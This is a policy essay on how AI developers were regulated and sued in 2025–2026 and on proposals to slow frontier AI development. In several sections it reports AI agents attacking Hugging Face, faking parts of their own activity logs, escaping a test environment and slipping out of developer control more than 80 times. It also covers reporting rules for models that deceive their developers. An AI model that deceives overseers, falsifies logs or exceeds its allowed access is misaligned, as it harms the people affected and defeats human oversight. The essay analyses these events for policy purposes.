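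### New paperwork in California, and an incident nobody had to report

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own precautions and disclose them, and officials check the disclosures. In the law's first year, however, companies disclosed much more than officials checked.

Anthropic and OpenAI already had voluntary safety frameworks, and each wrote a separate document to show how it complied with California's new law. An analysis for the state Assembly had noted that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures. The bill only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, so a company could comply by accurately describing a weak plan. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators traded away safety and liability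 provisions to get the law passed.

SB 53 turned a company's promises about its own conduct into legal duties. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards against deception and sabotage, which OpenAI's framework called for in models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

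The dispute shows that SB 53 gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, because they can be fined for breaking a precise promise but have a defence if the promise was vague. Some companies were already making their frameworks vaguer before the law took effect. Minimum standards that companies can't write for themselves would remove much of this incentive.

The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident was the first serious test of the reporting rules. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the emergency office said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

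*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why some security incidents need not be reported. California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident in the same four ways. Three of the definitions require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception was not what an evaluation was designed to provoke and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An attack that injured nobody could easily fail the condition about catastrophic risk. Even when an incident must be reported, the report needs little more than a date and a short summary.

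When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The outside investigators later found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This finding makes deception much easier to prove, but someone would still have to show a higher risk of catastrophe. A law meant to gather evidence of danger works badly if a company has to prove the danger before it reports anything.

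Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. That bill's requirements for yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down might have helped more than its reporting rule. The reporting rule would also have applied only to incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI's lawyers could have made a similar argument.

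A month after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed the year before (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suspected that stricter rules would also help OpenAI keep its lead. The company's change of position is better evidence of the effect of public embarrassment than of the effect of SB 53.

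SB 53 may have had effects that outsiders can't see. Companies must summarise the risks of their internal models every few months, so a company that had never assessed those risks would have to start. But the reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to CalMatters' digest of the bill, and the state's first anonymised summary of incidents is not due until 2027, according to ZwillGen. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted this problem, because the law relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find violations.

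States have started to set rules for AI audits. Illinois passed the first law requiring outside safety audits, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). In September 2026, California created a register of AI auditors and a system for accrediting some of them. Developers still do not have to hire an auditor, though an audit can help them limit their liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Governor Newsom then ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward and to consider placing accredited auditors inside frontier companies.

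### Europe's first requests for information

More than two dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Signing is a poor guide to conduct, since xAI got a worse grade than Meta in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 ratings.

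The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, within a month of gaining its powers. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Many developers had therefore treated even a paperwork duty as optional while nobody could enforce it. (Some had an excuse, because models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.)

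The other set of requests concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, reports that the AI Office questioned both companies about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. The Office had already read the companies' voluntary disclosures and found them insufficient. This is an advantage over SB 53, under which officials had no report to assess.

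OpenAI also filed a serious-incident report with the EU that it may not have been required to file (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its duties apply to models placed on the European market, so they may not cover the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face attack. A company facing a fine of 3 percent of its revenue has a good reason to report when in doubt, though OpenAI might have filed anyway, since it had already published so much.

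By early December, the only known enforcement of the safety rules was the AI Office's requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, thinks the requests reveal what the office expects of developers. So far they have produced only documents, though they may lead to better monitoring or stricter testing.

### Orders and lawsuits that changed products

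Italy is the clearest early example of a regulator changing what an AI company did. On 30 March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day.

In April, the regulator listed its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, let them object to its use in training, correct or erase false statements about them on request, and ask users their age. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April with a new privacy notice, an objection form for Europeans and an age question. It said that for technical reasons it could not correct false statements, but offered to delete them.

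The order almost certainly caused these changes. ChatGPT had run for four months without them, and OpenAI introduced them within four weeks of losing a national market. The regulator had less success with its demand that OpenAI add a real age check by the end of September 2023. In December 2024, it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because children could still easily get access, and OpenAI challenged the fine. OpenAI did not announce a system for estimating users' ages until September 2025, after the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued the company.

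The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. Within a week, OpenAI promised parental controls. The attorneys general of California and Delaware then told its board that recent deaths were "unacceptable", in a letter reported by MLex, and OpenAI introduced the controls on 29 September. The attorneys general had unusual leverage because OpenAI needed their consent to restructure itself as a more conventional company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later said he was "encouraged" by OpenAI's response, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). The lawsuit and the letter probably sped up the controls, though OpenAI may have been planning some version already.

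Character.AI, whose users chat with invented personalities, moved more slowly but went further. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company announced new warnings and filters the same day, and a separate model for teenagers that December. In October 2025, it said it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. By then, more families had sued, federal regulators had opened an inquiry and senators had proposed a ban. The company itself mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. The combined pressure clearly worked, but it is impossible to say how much Garcia's suit achieved on its own. The change was also a smaller concession than it might seem, because the company estimated that under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users.

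California has since made some of these protections compulsory. A law signed in September 2026, which includes a part called Adam's Law, will require companion chatbots to limit children by default to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. A company can abandon a voluntary change when public attention moves on, and a law is one way to make the change last.

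xAI's chatbot Grok shows why the third condition matters. Around the end of 2025, people on Musk's social network X began using Grok to undress women and children in photographs. On 9 January 2026, X limited image requests to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation on 12 January. On 14 January, Bonta opened another investigation, and X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes, even for subscribers.

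Reuters reporters then asked Grok to alter photographs of colleagues and told it that the people in them did not consent. It produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. The restrictions had improved Grok's public posts, but a regulator that relied only on X's announcement would have missed most of the problem. The EU opened its own investigation of X later in January, and since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI systems that make such images.

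### Why visible harms are easier to fix

These cases had advantages that a campaign against rare catastrophes would lack. There were victims whose families could sue, and anyone could test the product to see if it had changed. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning. With that many cases, a company or a regulator can find out within days if a new safeguard works.

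A year without an AI catastrophe is weak evidence that a rule works, just as a year without a drug disaster like thalidomide would be. If the risk of a catastrophe is 0.1 percent a month, a rule that halves it raises the chance of a year without one only from 98.8 to 99.4 percent. Regulators would have to rely on near misses and inspections, but SB 53 did not even require a report of the Hugging Face attack.

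The cost to the company is also very different, because parental controls do not delay the next model. In Gan's model, a lab that arrives a month later loses about 2.75 percent of everything it expects to own. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is $27.5 billion, or 27,500 times California's maximum penalty. The largest EU fine on a company with revenue of $30 billion would be $900 million, about what the $1 trillion company would lose from one day's delay. Fines of this size might persuade a developer to test its models more carefully or file reports on time, but they could not make it slow down for long. An order that shuts a product out of a market is much harder to treat as a business expense, as OpenAI found in Italy.

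### The limits of making companies pay

David Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on limits to the speed of development. There is a good case for liability. Officials do not have to predict which model will be dangerous or approve anyone's plans. A developer that must pay for the harm its product causes can choose the cheapest way to prevent it, and a small company with a harmless product pays nothing. Courts also seem willing to apply old law to AI. In May 2025, the judge in Garcia's case treated Character.AI's app as a product, at least for claims about design defects. A new California law stops developers from arguing that an AI system acted on its own, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026).

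But liability, like the penalty in Tan's model, works only if the company can pay and a court survives to make it pay. A precaution that lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10 billion to society. But a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so the precaution is worth only $1 billion to the company, which will refuse to spend $2 billion on it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

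Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy. An insurer has to pay when the company can't, so it has a reason to inspect the company and charge more for carelessness. But insurers need past losses to set a price, and they rely on disasters not striking all their customers at once. Athrappully reports that, according to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic warned in a November securities filing that the harm from an AI catastrophe could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. Insurance could still help with accidents that cost millions or billions.

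The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay for the risk of catastrophe before one happens. When a company causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse, courts would add punitive damages for the risk it took. Suppose a company's practices create an expected loss of $10 billion a year from disasters too big to compensate, and a 10 percent chance each year of a smaller accident that reveals the same carelessness. Punitive damages of $100 billion after the smaller accident would make the company's expected payment $10 billion a year, equal to the expected loss.

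The Hugging Face attack looks like the kind of near miss that Weil has in mind. But it did little damage, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation for actual harm. If Hugging Face's losses were $10 million, that guideline would limit punitive damages to about $90 million. Legislators could allow more for AI, but they might face a constitutional challenge. Courts would also have to decide how bad the accident could have been, and experts disagree about that.

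### Suing before the disaster

In 2026, several plaintiffs asked courts to prevent harm instead of ordering compensation afterwards. Florida was the first to sue, filing against OpenAI and Altman personally in June. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state's claims included negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and that it sought up to $10,000 per violation. The suit was mostly about harm to ChatGPT's users, but in September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight.

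After Florida's request, OpenAI said that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Fortune had already reported in August that OpenAI had paused some internal work on its Astra model because of the Hugging Face attack. If the two reports describe the same pause, Florida's request came too late to have caused it. The request may have made the pause longer or more public, though OpenAI has not said so. The judge had not ruled on the request by mid-November.

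California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from, ignored warning signs, and misled the public about its precautions. Its title page cites California's long-standing laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state wants a judge to order better safeguards and make OpenAI give up profits from risky practices (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). It also wants $2,500 per violation (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had strengthened its safeguards since July, and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has found.

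The investigation has already brought out one important fact. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta had served a subpoena on the company on 1 October, as the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes. It is unclear how serious most of the 80 cases were, and the complaint accuses OpenAI of withholding the details. Still, a legal demand produced a number that neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's own reports had given the public. If each case counted as one violation, the penalty would be about $200,000, so the orders matter far more than the fine. (Courts can count violations in other ways that would raise the total.)

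The nonprofits' suit of 12 November asks for much more. Public Citizen and three other groups want a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current one. They quote the companies' leaders on the danger. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, the groups rely on the same unfair competition law as the state and say they had to divert money from other work to deal with the harm from AI. The diverted money matters because private plaintiffs can use this law only if they have lost money or property, and California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that a group's diverted resources can count as such a loss.

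A judge who accepted all of this would still have trouble writing the order. A new model might be better than the old one at medicine but worse at hacking, and somebody would have to decide whether that made it more capable. The order would also freeze the five companies at different levels and leave every other developer free to pass them. In an earlier case, a Hawaii resident sued to make OpenAI pause there until it adopted stronger safety measures. OpenAI argued that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. Judges who doubt their expertise may find that persuasive. California's suit has better prospects because it concerns one company's testing, and a judge can order a secure test environment without deciding how fast AI should advance.

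Lawsuits are also slow. Santa Clara County sued lead paint manufacturers for public nuisance in 2000, and the case ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019. A judge can issue a temporary order within weeks, but only if the plaintiffs show that they are likely to win. Otherwise, the models in these complaints will be long obsolete by the verdict. The threat of a suit may influence a company more than the suit itself, particularly if the company wants to sell shares and must describe its legal risks to investors.

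### When the government wants fewer safeguards

A government can also influence developers as a customer, and it may use that influence to weaken a company's limits on how its AI is used. In July 2025, the US Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic prohibited the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026, the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

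Anthropic refused. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said ruled out the same uses. After criticism, OpenAI added clearer wording against spying on Americans. In March, a federal judge in California blocked the action against Anthropic, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

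The department made a serious argument that an elected government, not a contractor, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Anthropic's limits also concerned what customers do with its models, and would not have prevented something like the Hugging Face attack. But the dispute should worry anyone who expects public contracts to make AI safer. When one company held out, the department punished it and turned to a rival, the same competitive pressure that companies face in any market.

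During the dispute, Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause, but the department's pressure was probably not the reason. People inside the company had begun pushing for that change much earlier, and Anthropic kept the two limits the department wanted removed. OpenAI's conduct is harder to interpret, because it had its own commercial reasons to want the contract.

The money gave the department little power. The contract was worth $100 million a year, less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, which that February was on course to reach $14 billion. The supply-chain label was a much bigger threat because it could drive away every company that also sells to the military. A government that wanted safer AI could refuse to buy any frontier model without an independent audit, which would be quicker than passing a law. But a developer could give up such a contract as easily as Anthropic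 did, unless the government again put pressure on its other customers.

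## Proposed limits on the speed of AI development and how they could be enforced

The laws passed in California, New York and Europe require developers to test, document and report, but leave them free to improve their models as fast as they can. In the second half of 2026, company leaders, researchers and members of Congress proposed rules that would limit that speed. Such a rule needs something to measure, someone to decide when a developer has reached the limit, and a penalty large enough to outweigh the advantage of breaking the rule.

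### A waiting period for models that build models

Amodei's November essay outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and controls on the pace of frontier development as a whole. The first three would mostly require what Anthropic and OpenAI already do to some extent. thezvi supports them but doubts they would restrain an unwilling company, which could satisfy the law with a risk report that revealed little.

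The speed limit, a newer proposal, would make a developer that had trained a much more capable model wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic's own 14-day version exempts safety work. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from getting out of control.

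Simple arithmetic supports the comparison. Suppose a developer needs each new model to build the next, and building it takes T days. With a compulsory wait of w days, each generation takes T + w days, so progress continues at T/(T + w) of its old speed. A 75-day wait would slow progress by 29 percent if a generation took 180 days, and by 94 percent if automation had cut that to five days. With that wait, a developer could complete fewer than five generations a year, however fast the research became.

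In practice the limit would be looser, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Gould and Bostock assumed this when they estimated a delay of only about four months.

Developers could also look for ways around the rule. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, and a regulator would have to decide whether they counted as one new model or four. If the rule covered only large improvements, a company could divide a large one into several small ones. The regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the best one that had already completed its wait. Separating safety research from capability research is harder, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and more useful. Ordinary programming is also hard to classify, because Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems,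 and some of it presumably helps to train the next Claude. Embedded evaluators with access to the logs could catch obvious cheating, but they would need detailed rules about what was allowed.

### A ceiling that rises as safety improves

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable AI may become. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that humans could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. Developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and cross each one only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved.

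OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p).

A model that always gave the correct token a 25 percent chance would have a perplexity of 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. At 50 percent, its perplexity would be 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

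Developers already track perplexity during training, and it improves smoothly, so they could anticipate when a model will reach a threshold. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI also measures it on its own private code, so outsiders cannot check the results.

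An independent body could solve the comparison problem by testing every company's models on the same secret texts. It would have to average over characters rather than tokens, because companies divide text into tokens differently. The other, more serious weakness is that a developer at the limit could keep improving its model through reinforcement learning without lowering its perplexity. OpenAI therefore wants other evaluations as well, but each one added to the limit would give companies more room to argue about whether they have reached it.

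The first threshold would concern whether people can still monitor what models do. One milestone Pachocki has in mind is a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). That is sensible, given AISI's evidence that the present methods are failing. But OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would verify that companies respected it, or what would happen to those that did not.

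Amodei and OpenAI disagree mainly about who should decide. OpenAI relies on an agreement among companies, while Amodei wants public agencies or licensed outsiders to test models and be able to block their training or release. OpenAI's approach depends on voluntary restraint, which in Fudenberg and Koh's model lasts only if the danger is high enough and each firm quickly sees what the other is doing. OpenAI took a step towards meeting the second condition by publishing its own perplexity record.

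### Limits on computing power

A regulator can count chips more easily than it can judge a model's abilities. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project suggests that frontier companies should use at least 80 percent of their compute to serve customers, leaving at most 20 percent for research and training. He thinks they now use perhaps half for research. His rough guess is that the rule would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent and make AI cheaper for customers.

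Gan's formulas give a similar figure. Cutting the share of compute used for research from 50 to 20 percent would slow research by 37 percent at first and lengthen the takeoff from 18 months to about 23.5. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 63 percent. Total compute keeps growing in the model, so after eight months a company limited to 20 percent would be using as many chips for research as it had before the rule. Limiting the amount of compute used for research, rather than the share, would be much stricter.

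Kokotajlo thinks inspectors could check the split without much expertise. That may be optimistic, because much of modern training consists of models attempting tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers. To tell the two apart, inspectors would need to know where the models' answers went. They would also have to count chips that a company rented from others or used abroad.

The Institute for Progress would wait before imposing any limit of this kind. The government would first decide which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, it would have incentives to move compute and staff from that research to serving customers, developing new applications or making AI safer. Little would be lost under this approach if automation stalls. Fist and Khan cite a simple METR forecast that AI will be able to do over 99 percent of AI research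 tasks by 2032, but they add that shortages of compute or data could hold capability growth to today's rate. It is hard to write a threshold that will still make sense when a company reaches it. Anthropic, for example, had to revise its own definition of runaway progress twice in 2026.

Better algorithms create a different problem, because they let developers train equally capable models with less compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The strictest duties in California's and New York's laws begin at 10^26 operations, so some of the world's most capable models may fall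 below that threshold, depending on how officials count the operations.

A fixed threshold would also become weaker every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year and 4.6 × 10^23 after three. A regulator could lower the threshold sixfold each year to keep up, but it would soon be supervising universities and small companies.

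This objection is strong against limits on the size of a training run but weaker against limits on research compute, because researchers need chips to discover better algorithms as well as to use them. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A government that wanted to slow progress would therefore do better to limit the total compute a company uses for research than the size of its largest model.

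### Approval before release, and the bills in Congress

In June 2026, Amodei proposed treating new models somewhat like new aircraft, which need approval before they carry passengers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted to require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and to give the government power to block models that were too dangerous.

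Requiring approval before release protects customers and the public from a model that fails its tests, but it does little to slow development. A company waiting for permission to sell a model could still use it to build a better one, although the lost revenue might eventually slow it down. To limit speed directly, approval would have to come before training or before internal use. Unlike his June proposal, Amodei's November proposal would also restrict how companies use their models internally.

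Members of Congress have proposed all of these approaches, though none had become law by early December. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after a discussion draft (*Congress moves at tech pace*). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares Trahan's revised version with two competing bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

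| Bill | Effect on the speed of development |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No speed limit and no binding federal safety standards, though the government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Indirect: developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Direct: the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | A pause in advanced AI development, and a ban on superintelligence and on systems with listed "precursor" traits |

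The SAFE AI Act comes closest to pacing AI development. It would also place government evaluators inside companies, so officials could check compliance themselves. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, as long as the whole takeoff in Gan's model. A temporary rule, such as a fixed waiting period, could take effect sooner, while the new agency hired staff.

The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar is the strictest proposal. Its list of traits would have to separate dangerous systems from useful ones very precisely, and Reason magazine argues that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Reason also reports that in November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That ban would be closer to Amodei's speed limit, but it would have to define how much AI help with AI development is too much.

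### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

Competition law makes it risky for companies to set limits among themselves. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If the leading developers agreed to postpone their next models, a court might treat the agreement as rivals keeping better products off the market. A safety motive would not necessarily protect them. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to restrict competitive bidding to keep buildings and bridges safe.

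The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Companies can share safety techniques, publish their methods and lobby together for a law with less legal risk. They could probably also agree on how to test models. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman suggested developers establish shared norms for evaluating models and challenging one another's safety cases. An agreement about when each company may train or release a model is much harder to defend legally.

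Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a plan. A favourable answer would help, but it would not stop a customer, a state or a foreign regulator from suing. Congress could protect companies better by exempting regulator-approved agreements about the pace of development from antitrust law, while keeping the ban on fixing prices or dividing up customers. An expiry date would make it harder for companies to use the exemption to form a permanent cartel, as Doctorow and Gomez fear.

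A law that imposed the limit directly would avoid most of this problem, because companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other. This is a major advantage of Amodei's approach over OpenAI's.

### Plan A: a treaty to delay superintelligence

A domestic law would not bind China. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes an agreement that would. Its scenario has the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 in several stages:

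1. Both governments declare where their AI chips are and admit each other's inspectors. Chipmakers may sell only to licensed customers.
2. Large-scale AI research stops for about six months in 2029.
3. Training resumes in monitored data centres. Developers must make a safety case that the risk is below a government cap, and both countries raise a common ceiling on capability at the same rate.
4. In the mid-2030s, development pauses again at AI that matches the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment inside secure data centres.
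5. Superintelligence follows in about 2040, or later if nobody has solved alignment.

Ordinary customers would still have access to capable AI. In the scenario, the world economy grows extremely fast during the delay, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs.

The most unusual feature of *AI 2040 transparency plan* is that it would make nearly all frontier research public, including code and experiments, while keeping the models' weights secret. Outsiders could then look for mistakes in a company's safety case, and no company could gain much by discovering a better algorithm first. In Gan's model, publishing all capability research immediately also removes the contest between labs.

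To protect the weights, the plan would limit the data leaving a research centre to about one megabyte a second. At that rate, a thief who could use the whole connection would need 23 days to steal a two-terabyte model. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that theft over the network would take decades, but it would take that long only with much larger models or a tighter limit. The public record of everything that leaves may therefore protect the weights more than the data limit does.

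Openness would also help anyone running a secret project. The AI Futures Project very roughly guesses that two thirds of algorithmic progress would leak, compared with 14 percent if researchers had to stay inside a sealed site. It accepts this leakage because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than secret projects, and it would try to prevent the most dangerous algorithms from being invented.

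The plan depends heavily on that restraint. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could account for 98.5 percent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 percent that a government might hide. It estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach a dangerous lead. But if algorithms kept improving sixfold a year and every improvement leaked, then after about two years and four months the hidden chips could train any model that all the chips together could have trained at the start. If two thirds of the progress leaked, that would take about three and a half years.

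### What happens if someone cheats

If one country broke the agreement openly, the other could destroy its newer data centres. The AI Futures Project calls this *mutually assured compute destruction*. New chips might need regular codes from the rival country and stop working without them. The two governments could also build their new data centres in third countries (for example, American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada), so that attacking them would be less likely to start a wider war.

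The purpose is to undo the growth in compute during the delay. In Kokotajlo's example, countries are a year away from superintelligence when they sign in 2029. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, they might have enough extra chips to get there in a month. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that this matters most to people who are otherwise optimistic, because anyone who thinks the present race will almost certainly kill everyone has little to lose from a faster one. An optimist who puts the risk at 10 percent, and expects a shortage of compute to prevent runaway progress, might find that a failed treaty had created the danger it was meant to avoid.

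Threatening to destroy data centres could create its own dangers. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that radar can detect a nuclear missile, but experts would have to judge whether an AI project had become dangerous, and they often disagree. A country whose economy relied less on AI might also destroy both sides' data centres to gain an advantage unrelated to safety.

The same critic objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning while they are in use. American regulators think the method is dangerous but Chinese regulators disagree, so the two presidents bargain and threaten each other by telephone. One of the plan's authors replied that even an agreement this loose would be better than the present situation, and invited proposals for a better one. That may be true, but governments would be reluctant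 to let their economies depend on a rival's decisions without knowing how disputes would be settled. One possible rule is that a disputed method stays banned until both sides approve it. Disagreements would then cause delay instead of a crisis, though each country could veto the other's progress.

Another weakness is privacy. The plan would let at most the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips worldwide run AI that keeps no record of what people ask, compared with up to 100 billion with full records. The private share would be about one millionth, in a world where people use AI for almost everything. The author conceded that the plan would still work with a much larger private share, so governments could fix this.

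The group behind Plan A estimates a 5 to 20 percent chance that governments will adopt something like it, and Kokotajlo thinks the plan would still carry a roughly 15 percent chance of catastrophe. If the risk would otherwise be 75 percent, a 5 to 20 percent chance of adoption would lower the overall risk by 3 to 12 percentage points. In about 100 war games run by the group, countries have fairly often agreed to shut down their AI, but usually too late.

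Kokotajlo has since changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before approaching China. This seems wiser, because American safety measures would not all have to wait for a treaty, and Chinese developers who copy American models would slow down somewhat too.

### What two rival governments could check today

Compute is the easiest part of AI to verify because few companies can make advanced chips and large data centres use as much electricity as a city. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), inspectors could, now or in the near future, check how much compute a developer has, roughly where it is, and whether the developer is using it to train models or to run finished ones. They might also be able to check where training data came from and whether a model has passed its safety tests.

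Governments could start counting chips and visiting data centres almost immediately. Establishing exactly what the chips were doing would take longer, and Alexander expects suitable monitoring equipment to need another one or two years of work. The AI Futures Project estimates that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. These costs are small compared with those of the data centres themselves, so governments could develop the equipment now without committing to a treaty.

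Smuggling makes it harder to count chips accurately. Kokotajlo points out that if the Chinese government does not know where smuggled chips have gone, it cannot prove that it isn't hiding them. He would therefore enforce export controls properly or repeal them. Enforcement has the added benefit of preserving the American lead while negotiations continue.

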